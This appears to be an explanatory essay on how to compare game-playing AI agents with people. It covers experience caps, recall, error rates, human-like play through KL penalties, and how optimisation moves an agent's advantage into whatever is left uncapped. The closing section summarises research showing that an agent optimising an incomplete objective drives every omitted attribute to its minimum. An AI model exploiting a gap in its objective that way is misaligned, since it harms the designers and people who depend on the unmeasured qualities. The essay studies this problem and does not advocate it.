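People also benefit from other people's practice. OpenAI Five repeatedly gave up the side of the map that was easier for it to defend in exchange for control of its opponents' easier side. This had become the prevailing tactic among professionals in the previous few years. The commentator Blitz said he learned it only after eight years of play, from a professional team. The program found it through self-play. A fair count of Blitz's experience would include some of that team's, though it's hard to say how much.

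An agent also benefits from its designers' experience. Rerun, the second Dota agent, needed far less computation than the first, but Berner and colleagues acknowledge that they had learned how to build the final system by training the first agent. A cap on the number of games Rerun itself played would not account for that experience.

Designers can also greatly reduce the practice an agent needs by rewarding it for well-chosen intermediate achievements as well as for winning. OpenAI normally trained its one-on-one agent this way. When it based the reward only on whether an agent won or lost, training was about ten times slower, and the agent reached only semi-professional level.

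A cap on new games might also lead to an agent training repeatedly on the same ones. Berner and colleagues tested this kind of reuse in small training runs of about a week. Training on each stretch of play two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and training on it eight times might prevent an agent from becoming competent at all.

Learning speed was measured by the number of updates to the network. An agent that uses each game twice and learns half as fast needs twice as many updates, but each update needs only half as much new play, so it needs about as many games as an agent that uses each game once. A method that learned better from old games could do much more under the same cap.

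An experience cap can therefore be far too strict for one learning method and too loose for another. Under a cap of 29,200 hours, OpenAI Five would still have been wandering around the map. A method that learned as much per hour as a person does, and forgot nothing, might rise well above human level.

Another option is to change the game shortly before a match, so that past practice is less useful. This tests how well practice carries over, without anyone having to count the hours of practice. DeepMind did something like this by accident when its internal rating system ran AlphaStar agents on maps other than the one used in the December matches. The agents still played well, though not as well as on the familiar map.

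However, both sides need a similar chance to adapt. OpenAI moved its program to a new version of Dota eight days before the program played OG. It used a technique it called "surgery" to transfer the trained network into the changed game without loss of skill, then continued training. At 180 years of play a day, eight days would amount to 1,440 years of play.

### Perfect recall

In 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½. It used stored tables of opening moves and endgame positions, so it needed little computation at the start and end of a game. Its developers prepared most thoroughly for the openings they expected from Kasparov, but none of the preparation aimed specifically at him came up in the match. Kasparov argued that he should have been able to see Deep Blue's earlier games.

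Tournament rules generally forbid people to consult tables during a game. Canaan and colleagues ask whether a person facing a computer should be allowed the same tables, a summary of the program's most common openings, or even its source code.

They also consider two extremes. If it makes no difference whether knowledge is in a player's head or in a notebook, one could let the person consult the program itself, and the match would become the program against itself. One could instead ban every technique that seems unfair in a machine. But any technique can be described as following written instructions, so eventually the machine would have no way to play. The comparison doesn't determine where to stop, so the designer has to decide based on the purpose of the match.

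Exact recall also matters in card games. In bridge, everyone sees the cards as they are played, and a program can remember every one. Many people keep track of the trumps and the high cards but lose count of the rest. Limiting how quickly the program plays doesn't remove this advantage.

Learned agents don't always keep a full record of a game. During a game, AlphaStar's network stored a fixed number of values as its memory and updated them whenever it acted. This compressed summary was enough to keep track of what it had built and where it had looked.

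People may also remember their opponents better than such agents do. During OpenAI Five's four days of public play, one team beat it ten times in a row, according to Canaan and colleagues. Those ten games were almost a quarter of its losses, and the streak suggests that the team had found a weakness the program didn't correct between games.

### What an agent would have to forget

Developers usually try to prevent forgetting, so a designer who wants an agent with human-like memory has to add some forgetting back. DeepMind's researchers found that simple forms of self-play often produced agents that forgot how to beat earlier strategies, so they kept old versions of each agent as opponents. The current agents played most often against the versions that were beating them.

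This is easiest with a table of openings. Before each lookup, the software could decide at random whether the agent remembers the line, with a probability that falls as time passes:

R = e^(−t/S)

Here t is the time since the agent last reviewed the line, and S is larger for lines it has practised more. If S is 30 days, the agent would recall a line it reviewed 10 days ago 72% of the time, and one it reviewed 60 days ago 14%. When recall fails, the agent still has to choose a move. Someone who half remembers an opening may play a move from a similar one, so the software should sometimes do the same.

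In a trained network, information about one opening is mixed with information about chess in general, so there is no separate entry for that opening that a designer could delete. The designer could instead train a new network without the relevant games, then check whether it plays that opening any better than other unfamiliar positions.

Making an agent forget within a game would need a different method. A StarCraft player who saw an enemy building three minutes ago may remember that it exists but not exactly where it was. Software could make the agent's old observations less precise, or delete some of them. Organisers could also limit how many of the other side's past games each side may study.

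All these methods need figures from human records. Without them, designers could repeat the mistake DeepMind made with AlphaStar, when it set action caps that matched human statistics without accounting for how people produced those numbers. A program that forgets 28% of its openings is like a person only if people forget about as many, and the same ones.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of making an error at every decision, and one error doesn't make the next more or less likely. Its chance of making n decisions without an error is

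(1 − p)ⁿ

| Error rate per decision | 40 decisions | 200 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 67% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |

An agent with a 1% error rate and one with a 0.1% error rate are hard to tell apart in a single decision, because both are nearly always right. Over 200 decisions, the more reliable agent is six times as likely to finish without an error, even if it acts no faster and its best moves are no better than the other agent's.

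Fatigue also changes when errors happen. If a person's error rate rises steadily from 0.5% to 1.5% over 200 decisions, while a machine's stays at 1%, both have about a 13% chance of making no errors. But the person has a 47% chance of making no errors in the first 100 decisions and only a 28% chance in the second 100, while the machine has a 37% chance in each half. A short test at the start would therefore favour the person, and one at the end would favour the machine.

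These sums matter most when a single error can ruin the result. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions per game, so a 0.1% error rate would mean about 20 errors each game. Most would do little harm, because most individual actions in Dota have little effect.

Assuming that errors are independent can also make a machine look more reliable than it is. A program may make the same mistake whenever a certain situation arises, and an opponent who discovers this can keep recreating that situation.

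A machine's play can also get worse late in a game, though not from fatigue. One viewer of AlphaStar's live loss to MaNa thought it played at a professional level for about eight minutes, then seemed to run out of plans. Early in its training, OpenAI Five tended to win in under 20 minutes or fall behind and lose slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. An agent may play long games badly because it has had less practice at their later stages.

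Top players regard human weakness as important. Kasparov mentioned fear and the need to rest as differences between himself and Deep Blue. Ke Jie, a leading Go player who lost to AlphaGo, said that psychological factors might be "the weakest part of human beings". But we can't tell from either comment how many points or games people lose because of fatigue.

To test whether fatigue causes errors, researchers could give the same players positions of equal difficulty early and late in a long session, in random order. Counting errors in ordinary games would not be enough, because late positions differ from early ones and players often have less time on the clock.

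### Ten hours in Tokyo, and a rematch

AtCoder, a Japanese programming-contest organiser, invites 12 of the world's best competitors to its annual finals in Tokyo. In the heuristic division, they write programs for a problem with too many possible solutions to check every one, and better solutions score more points. An OpenAI model also competed in 2025.

Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won after ten hours of work. He had once worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the paper on OpenAI Five. GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* (2025) reports that he scored about 1.81 trillion points to the model's 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5%. He was "completely exhausted" and, in his own words, "barely alive". heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reports that he had apparently hardly slept during three days of competitions.

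The model worked without human help for the full ten hours. The Decoder reported that the model started strongly, briefly lost the lead and regained it, before Dębiak passed it at the last moment. The human took the lead when he was presumably most tired, which is good evidence that tirelessness doesn't guarantee victory in a long contest. Fatigue may still have had an effect, because a rested Dębiak might have won by more.

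A long run without errors is also less important in this kind of contest, because competitors can correct their mistakes, though doing so takes time. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), they can resubmit without a penalty, and only their last valid submission counts in the final test.

Between the two finals, Sakana AI announced that its agent had come first in another AtCoder heuristic contest, ahead of 804 human participants, using $1,300 worth of computation.

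The AI easily won the two-day 2026 final. The task was to arrange mirrors, beam splitters and light-absorbing blocks on a 20-by-20 grid to produce 100 different levels of brightness, with at most 200 changes to the parts. In *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, the Korean journalist 안 reports that a human briefly led on the second day, but that OpenAI's system finished with nearly the maximum 50 billion points, about seven times the best human score.

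The organisers chose a problem meant to favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Dębiak's rough guess was that people would have needed at least a few more days to catch up.

Competitors had to wait at least five minutes between submissions and couldn't submit anything between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. The five-minute wait is a mechanical limit, and competitors could use that time as they liked. The overnight break helped the humans by letting them rest if OpenAI's system stopped too, but if the system kept working, it gained up to ten extra hours while people slept.

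The change from a narrow loss to an easy win doesn't show how much endurance mattered, because the problem, the length of the contest and the AI had all changed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the system used a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with extra software that let it use more computation on a problem. OpenAI's Borys Minaiev said that six months earlier they could not have solved most of the problems in the separate algorithm division.

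OpenAI's system won that division too, in a seven-hour contest on problems with exact answers. It solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. It took about three hours to solve one of the hardest problems. 안 reports that it solved another after nearly six hours and five wrong answers. Making new attempts for that long looks like an advantage in stamina, though the system may simply have been better at that problem, which no human solved.

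### Whether endurance and knowledge count as skill

Because people treat endurance and knowledge as part of each other's skill, it can seem odd to count them against a machine.

One reply is that people differ in these abilities only within a fairly narrow range. They all need sleep, forget things, and can play only so many games in a lifetime, so those who train well and manage their energy have an advantage when they compete. A machine that needs no sleep has an advantage that doesn't come from managing its energy better.

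But whether to remove the machine's advantage depends on the purpose of the comparison. An employer choosing between a person and a program for a ten-hour task has good reason to include fatigue and stored knowledge, because both affect the work. Canaan and colleagues add that a superhuman system is of little use as a replacement if it costs several times as much as hiring a person.

A researcher who wants to compare the quality of individual decisions should remove the effect of fatigue as far as possible. The researcher could keep sessions short and spread them over several days so that the person can rest, which is easier than simulating fatigue in the machine. The researcher could also give both sides the same positions.

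A machine's greater experience may be its main attraction for people who want to learn from it. In the early 1990s, IBM's Gerald Tesauro trained the backgammon program TD-Gammon by having it play more games against itself than any person could play. It played certain opening rolls differently from the experts of the time. Later computer analysis supported its choice, and human players now use it as the standard play for three of those rolls.

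A designer who wants an agent to behave as people typically do must also limit its endurance. Canaan and colleagues consider adding random errors to a program's judgement in stressful situations, but object that this would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player. That objection doesn't apply to a training partner or a believable opponent. The designer would still need to know when people make mistakes. An agent that errs as often in easy positions as in hard ones, or in the first hour as in the fifth, may match a person's average error rate without playing like a person.

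## Legal strategies that people do not play

AlphaZero's queen retreat is a move that anyone could make but hardly anyone would choose. Other game programs have found such moves, and limiting a program's speed, sight or endurance doesn't prevent them.

### Moves that anyone could have made

Backgammon provided an early example, a choice between two plays, either of which a beginner could make. With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, experts of the early 1990s often left a single piece exposed on a valuable point near home, hoping to cover it on the next turn. Tesauro's TD-Gammon chose instead to move one of its two rearmost pieces forward one space.

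AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol put a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, higher than convention recommended so early in the game. Commentators at first wondered whether it was a mistake. AlphaGo included a network trained to predict human moves, so it could estimate how likely a person was to play there. The usually quoted figure is one in ten thousand, but Canaan and colleagues give one in ten million. The move was very rare by either figure, but the difference matters if a designer wants to discourage such moves by a set amount.

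The queen retreat was part of a wider style. AlphaZero often gave up pieces with no prospect of winning them back soon, relying on the greater freedom of its other pieces to give it an advantage many moves later. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) remark that people find such programs' play hard to understand even when they can query the program and inspect its analysis.

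OpenAI Five's habits are harder to separate from its other advantages. Human Dota players usually assign each hero to one area of the map and only occasionally move it. According to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI Five moved its heroes back and forth much more often. It sometimes attacked with badly wounded heroes when people would have been cautious, and it readily used up resources and slow-recharging spells, which people tend to save for a better opportunity.

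Viewers of the games against OG noticed that OpenAI Five also spent gold on "buybacks", which revive a dead hero immediately, early in the game. OpenAI let the network control buybacks only for roughly the last fifth of its training, measured by computation.

Berner and colleagues caution that this style is hard to analyse rigorously and that their choice of rewards probably influenced it. Some of its strangeness may therefore come from OpenAI's rewards rather than from what wins at Dota.

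### Better ideas, machine-dependent ideas and mistakes

A strange move can be strange for different reasons:

- A *better idea* is one that people can use once they have seen it.
- A *machine-dependent idea* works only with a machine's control, perception or coordination.
- A *plain mistake* is a bad move that the agent's training failed to correct.

TD-Gammon's opening plays were better than the ones people had been using, since backgammon players adopted them and still use them. AlphaStar's strategy of massing Stalkers probably depended on being played by a machine, because it required very precise control.

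OpenAI Five's attacks with wounded heroes probably belong in the same category as the Stalkers. Berner and colleagues say the program had a "very finely-tuned understanding" of when such an attack was worth the risk. A person who copied the attacks would have to judge health by eye, without the exact figures the program received, and would probably lose more heroes.

The program's willingness to use powerful spells is harder to classify because whether it helps depends on the occasion. The spells it wasted in its loss to paiN Gaming look like plain mistakes, but by the time it beat OG, its readiness to cast such spells may have been an improvement on human caution.

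AlphaStar made the clearest mistakes. MaNa's transport raids exploited what Korzekwa calls AlphaStar's "blatant failure" to manage its units sensibly, and the version on the public ladder still seemed to have trouble with such raids. Korzekwa points out that the best human players don't have enough such obvious flaws to affect their games regularly.

A very strong agent can play far worse than a person in a situation that a professional would handle easily. People rarely make such mistakes, so an agent can fail a test of human-likeness by being too bad at something.

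Several tests could help tell the three apart. A researcher could impair the agent's control and see whether the same strategy still wins, which would test whether it depends on the machine. The researcher could also test whether people can use the strategy by teaching it to some players and comparing their results with those of players who practised something else. Letting opponents play the agent repeatedly would help expose mistakes. A stronger program can also evaluate the move, but its evaluation may hold only if a machine plays the rest of the game.

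### What people have learned from machines

The best evidence that people can adopt a machine's ideas comes from professional Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The study used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the move KataGo preferred. It covered only the first 60 moves of each game.

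The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. The analysis allowed for differences between individual players, so the rise doesn't simply reflect stronger players entering the game.

After superhuman programs appeared, professionals also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues measured this by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their records. One would otherwise expect this move to come later over time, because the number of known sequences keeps growing.

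New moves also became much better. Before the change, they scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the quality index. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09.

Shin and colleagues found improvements in human play that memorising the programs' moves would not easily explain. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but move quality also rose among the other 60%. It rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had left all known sequences by move 21. It also rose in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommendations, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

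These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they can't show how much each player understood. A player may learn a general pattern from a program and apply it in a new position without being able to explain it. The study also has no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs, so the causal case depends mainly on timing, but it is fairly strong because little had changed in the previous decades. Lee Sedol said, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more."

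Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a method for extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero's network. To teach these concepts, they showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them, and all four got better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues conclude that some of AlphaZero's knowledge may be new to people but still possible for them to understand.

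The experiment supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first, because a grandmaster may fail to solve a position at first even if its idea is already known in chess. The experiment also had only four players, and solving chosen positions is easier than recognising when to use an idea during a game.

An AI agent's advantage from unfamiliar strategy can shrink as people learn the strategy, even if the agent doesn't change. Typical human play also changes as a result. Jacob and colleagues built a Go model from professional games played between 1900 and 2014, before AlphaGo. A designer who used that model today to judge whether play is human-like might mark down moves that professionals have since learned.

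### Penalising distance from human play

A designer who wants to limit unfamiliar strategies can change the agent's objective so that strange moves cost something. This requires a human reference policy, written τ(a), which gives the probability that a person would choose move a in the current position. The agent's own policy is π(a), and Q(a) is the value it expects from the move. Jacob and colleagues subtract a penalty from that value, so the agent maximises

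Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / τ(a))

The second sum is the *KL divergence* of the agent's policy from the human one. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the agent puts more probability on moves that people seldom play. λ sets the agent's penalty for each unit of divergence.

When the agent has found its best policy, it can't gain by shifting a little probability from one move to another. This means that Q(a) − λ ln(π(a)/τ(a)) must be the same for every move. Rearranging gives the rule

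π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

The agent multiplies the human probability of each move by a factor that grows exponentially with the move's value. When λ is very large, the factor is nearly the same for every move, so the agent copies people. As λ approaches zero, the agent picks the most valuable move however rarely people play it, as long as its human probability isn't zero.

Suppose people play a move 0.1% of the time, and it is worth 1 more than every other move. Its weight is 0.001 × exp(1/λ), and the other moves have a combined weight of 0.999.

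| λ | Multiplier for the rare move | Chance that the agent plays it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% |

At λ = 0.5, the agent plays the move seven times as often as people do, but still hardly ever. At λ = 0.1, it plays the move almost every time. The switch happens over a narrow range, with even odds at about λ = 0.145, so a designer can't choose λ by guessing. The right value also depends on the scale of Q. If Q is the probability of winning, a gain of 1 would be the difference between certain defeat and certain victory, and most real gains would be far smaller.

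The two estimates for AlphaGo's move 37 would lead to very different results under this rule. Suppose again that the move is worth 1 more than the rest and λ is 0.1. The agent plays it 69% of the time if its human probability is one in ten thousand, but 0.2% of the time if that probability is one in ten million. The penalty depends most on the reference policy's estimates for such rare moves, which are also its least reliable because human records contain very few examples of them.

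The penalty also treats the three sorts of strange move alike. It makes them all less likely, but the agent still plays those it values highly enough. That works well for most machine-dependent ideas and for mistakes that the agent thinks are only slightly better than ordinary moves, but badly when the agent greatly overestimates a bad move. A designer who wants to discover better ideas would also lose some of them.

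Penalizing an agent for departing from human play doesn't remove every strange error. AlphaStar mishandled MaNa's raids even though, as Jacob and colleagues point out, its training included a KL penalty for departing from a policy learned from people. DeepMind used the penalty to help the agent explore and to preserve a variety of strategies, not to make the finished agent resemble a person.

### A little search makes a chess model more human

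The reference policy in chess is usually some version of Maia, which imitates human moves. Jacob and colleagues report that the weakest Maia models seem to play better than the people they imitate. This is likely because different players make different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often a sound one.

At the top of Maia's range, by contrast, the version trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 falls hundreds of rating points short of them, except in the fastest games. Strong players often choose a move by looking ahead, which Maia cannot do because it has no search.

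Jacob and colleagues therefore added the kind of search that AlphaZero uses. It starts from a policy that suggests promising moves, explores them, and shifts towards those with better results. This approximately maximises value minus a KL penalty, with the divergence taken in the opposite direction from the formula above. With Maia as the starting policy, the penalty pulls the search towards human play.

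They varied the strength of this pull and counted how often the program's first choice matched the human move. Each search examined only 50 lines of play.

| Pull towards human play | Chess players rated 1100 | Rated 1500 | Rated 1900 | Go professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 57.8% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 58.3% |
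| 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 57.1% |

In every column, some search improved the match with people, and too much made it worse. A weaker pull worked best for predicting stronger chess players, which makes sense if they plan further ahead and notice smaller differences in value. Most settings also made the program stronger. Some won more than 90% of games against the same model without search while also matching people more often.

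An agent can sometimes become more typical of humans without losing strength. But the improvements in matching human play are small, about one percentage point at best, and the strength tests were games between programs.

### Strange allies in Diplomacy

A chess player can win with moves that nobody else understands, but a player in the board game Diplomacy usually needs allies. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map. They all give their orders at the same time, and a unit may support another player's attack. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

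Self-play is a poor way to train an agent for the full game of Diplomacy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a policy that doesn't lose on average against any opponent. But when a game involves cooperation, copies of an agent may settle on conventions that people don't share. DORA, a self-play agent, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in the full game against six human-like agents.

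DORA's choices were also far from human ones. In tests by Jacob and colleagues, it predicted only 29.1% of the orders people gave their units. A related agent that started from a policy learned from people reached 37.8%. Starting from human data wasn't enough to keep the agent's play close to human play, because later training could move the policy away from that data.

Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy agent applied the KL penalty while planning each turn. It considered up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player and repeatedly adjusted every player's policy in response to the others. With λ at 0.1, it predicted human orders about as well as a pure imitator and scored 1.4 times as much against opponents that imitated people. With a much weaker penalty, λ at 0.001, it scored slightly higher and predicted human orders slightly better than planning with no penalty.

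*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the penalty to self-play training. It also replaced the single λ with a range of values, as though some players stick closely to custom and others mostly pursue points. The resulting agent is Diplodocus.

Two versions of Diplodocus entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and ranked first and third on a rating scale like the one used in chess.

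Diplodocus isn't designed to play entirely like a human, however. It predicts other players' orders using high values of λ, which keep the predictions close to human habits. It then looks for a good response using a low value, so its own orders can be further from human play than its predictions are.

Later in 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues added conversation in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. Their agent, Cicero, combined a language model with a planner trained by self-play, with a penalty for departing too far from human behaviour. It played 40 games in an anonymous online league, sent 5,277 messages, and scored more than twice the human average. That placed it in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

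The planner's penalty applied only to moves, so Cicero's messages had to be made human-like by other means. Experts examined messages written for 126 situations, before software filtered out bad ones. They judged only 37% to be particularly high quality and 87% to be consistent with the state of the game, so about one in eight contradicted it. People also misread the board, but other players would soon notice someone who often referred to units that weren't there, so the filters were important.

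### Matching a person's strength and timing

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, the human-like chess program that has been tested most thoroughly against people. Its network, trained on 91 million online games, predicts a person's moves, how long they would think and when they would resign.

Allie searches more in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. It examines ten times as many lines for a predicted ten seconds as for a predicted one second. Zhang and colleagues compared this adaptive search with other designs in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. For each design, they measured the gap between its playing strength and its opponents' ratings across the skill range.

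| Program | Human moves matched | Average gap in rating | Strength against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest version | 51.6% | 146 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 55.7% | 127 | 2136 |
| Allie, fixed search | 55.9% | 80 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 55.9% | 49 | 2528 |

With a gap of 49 points, the stronger side would score about 57% on average, so the games were nearly even. Adaptive and fixed search matched human moves equally often but differed by 210 points against the strongest opponents. Allie without search matched far more moves than Maia but was no stronger against those players. A high matching score is therefore weak evidence of strength, perhaps because a few critical moves decide many games but barely affect the score.

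Allie's timing and resignations were also fairly human. Its predicted thinking times correlated with people's real ones at 0.70, though they tended to be shorter. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where a person had resigned, and in only 0.1% of those where the person had played on.

Players still complained about Allie's blunders late in the game and its long pauses when there was only one reasonable move. These complaints are hard to weigh because everyone knew they were playing a program and may have been looking for faults. Allie's predictions in fact became more accurate towards the end of games. Zhang and colleagues suggest a test in which players don't know whether their opponent is a person.

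### The newest models of human play

Work since 2024 has improved the prediction of human moves and made it more personal. On the test set used for Allie, Maia-3 matched 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2, which replaced the nine Maia networks with one. The improvement over earlier models was larger for stronger players. A version of Maia-3 with about a sixteenth as many parameters scored 55.4%, so size made only a modest difference.

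Part of the progress came from showing the network how a game had reached its current position. Monroe and colleagues found that including the previous seven positions substantially improved prediction, while including 31 brought no significant further gain. The best move in chess depends only on the current board, apart from a few rules such as those on repeated positions, but people's moves also depend on the plans they have already formed. An agent that chooses each move afresh would not continue plans as people do, even if every move looked natural.

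Other researchers model narrower groups or single players. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses a separate model for each of seven skill levels, based on short sequences of moves. From the first eight moves by each side, it identifies a player's level up to 31.7% of the time, compared with 14% for a random guess. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) predicts the moves of an individual with few recorded games by finding similar known players, then adjusting to that person's choices. A designer could use such a model to penalise an agent for departing from one person's style rather than from an average of many.

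Better prediction doesn't by itself produce a typical human opponent, because play also depends on how an agent uses the predictions. Monroe and colleagues' gains in playing strength were for Leela, which uses the same network design as Maia-3, while Maia-3's score measures how well it predicts moves. An agent that always plays the most likely move will repeat itself in positions where people vary. If it chooses moves in proportion to their predicted probabilities, it will vary more and will sometimes make the rare blunders that people make.

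Adding a reward for winning makes the agent more consistent than people. Suppose people choose equally often between two moves, one of which is worth 0.5 more than the other. Under the earlier rule with λ = 0.1, the agent plays the worse move only 0.7% of the time. Because both moves are ordinary, the penalty for always choosing the better one is small, about a tenth of the penalty for always playing a move that people choose 0.1% of the time. An agent could therefore avoid common human errors all game without making an unusual move, and more powerful optimisation would gain more from choosing among ordinary moves.

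The records also leave out some human behaviour. Allie and Maia-3 both learned from blitz games, so their training data includes little of how people play when they can think for an hour. Monroe and colleagues excluded moves made under time pressure from both training and testing, so Maia-3 has no examples of how people play when they are about to run out of time.

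## Why optimisation moves advantage into whatever is uncapped

An agent penalised for strange moves can still choose better than people do among ordinary ones. This advantage may be the same as it was before the penalty, or it may have grown because training had fewer other ways to raise the agent's score. A designer can measure an unchanged advantage just once, before setting any limits, but if the advantage grows with retraining, that measurement is immediately out of date.

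An agent stays tireless when its speed is capped, but the cap doesn't make it more so. A program uses no resources to stay alert, so slowing it down frees none that could make it more alert. An advantage can grow only if something connects it to the capped ability. The connection may be a shared resource, such as training effort, attention or actions. AlphaStar, for example, could save up actions in quiet periods and use them in a fight.

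The connection may also be substitution, where an agent can get the same result by different means. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports that some language-model agents with outside tools thought briefly and called the tools often, while others thought for longer and made fewer calls, over 70% of which succeeded. Neither activity was capped, but the pattern suggests that thinking can partly replace acting.

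### A worked example

Suppose training can divide 14 units of effort between speed (s), coordination (c) and tactics (t), and that the agent's strength is

3√s + 2√c + √t

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of effort on an ability adds less than the one before. The best split is the one where a little extra effort would add the same amount whichever ability it went to, so 3/(2√s) = 2/(2√c) = 1/(2√t). With 14 units in total, that gives 9 for speed, 4 for coordination and 1 for tactics. The designer then caps speed at 1.

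| | Speed | Coordination | Tactics | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 9 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| Speed capped, agent not retrained | 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Speed capped, agent retrained | 1 | 10.4 | 2.6 | 11.1 |

The cap at first reduces the agent's strength by 6 points and leaves 8 units of effort unused. Retraining puts those units into coordination and tactics and recovers about half the loss. Coordination now contributes 6.4 points, up from 4.

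Coordination's share of the agent's strength is a misleading measure of this shift. The share rises from 29% to 50% as soon as the cap takes effect, before any retraining, because speed contributes less. Someone watching the capped agent play might conclude that its coordination had improved when it hadn't changed.

In this example a cap can never make the agent stronger, because an uncapped agent could choose the same split. Real training doesn't always find the best split, though, and AlphaStar's agents were slightly weaker when DeepMind removed their cap on actions.

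### When the advantage does not move

If the three abilities don't share a budget, capping one doesn't change the others. Suppose the agent has separate supplies of 9, 4 and 1 units that it can't exchange. Capping speed at 1 reduces its strength to 8, and retraining can't raise it. Much of an agent's perception works this way. The designer decides whether the agent receives a list of the whole map, and slowing the agent doesn't lengthen that list.

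Two abilities may also be *complements*, meaning that each is worth more when the agent has more of the other. Suppose strength is three times the smaller of s and c, plus t. The best split is then 7 units each in speed and coordination and none in tactics, which gives a strength of 21. If the designer caps speed at 1, coordination beyond 1 is useless, so the retrained agent cuts coordination from 7 to 1 and puts the 12 freed units into tactics, which gives a strength of 15.

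In a team game, an attack that needs five spells to land within half a second is worth little to agents too slow to carry it out. AlphaStar's massed Stalkers may also have depended on very fast control. If so, a cap on speed would have made the plan less attractive as well as harder to carry out.

### Rewarding only what can be measured

Economists have studied the same problem in people's jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a worker with several tasks whose employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. The argument goes like this:

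1. The teacher divides effort between basic skills (task 1) and higher-order thinking (task 2), at some personal cost.
2. The employer pays a bonus for results in task 1 and can't measure task 2.
3. The teacher puts more effort into task 1, until a little more would cost as much as it pays.
4. If both tasks draw on the same time and attention, effort on task 2 has now become more costly, so the teacher does less of it.

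The best bonus therefore depends on the task that the employer can't measure. If the teacher doesn't mind risk, it is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2 is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is how much the cost of a little more effort on one task rises with effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of task 2 rises as the teacher does more of it. Suppose B₁ is 3 and B₂ is 4. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the tasks compete for the teacher's effort and the best bonus is 1. If the ratio is 0, the tasks are independent and the best bonus is 3, as though task 2 didn't exist. If the ratio is −0.5, working on one task makes the other easier and the best bonus is 5.

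Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus for a building contractor who finishes on time is zero if the work is worthless without care that nobody can measure, and if the contractor can move effort freely between care and punctuality. The proof assumes that the contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Self-play training has no equivalent of this willingness, because it reinforces only what raises the score. An agent that starts from a human reference policy has something closer to it, since it already behaves somewhat as people do before the score has any effect.

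This theory of rewards also applies to caps. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. A cap on speed encourages coordination in the second way, perhaps without the designer meaning it to. Once the agent reaches the cap, extra speed brings no extra reward, so speed competes less with coordination for training effort.

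### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives an agent an objective that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so once those resources are fully used, the agent can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

Their first theorem is that if an agent keeps improving its score until it settles, every attribute that the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

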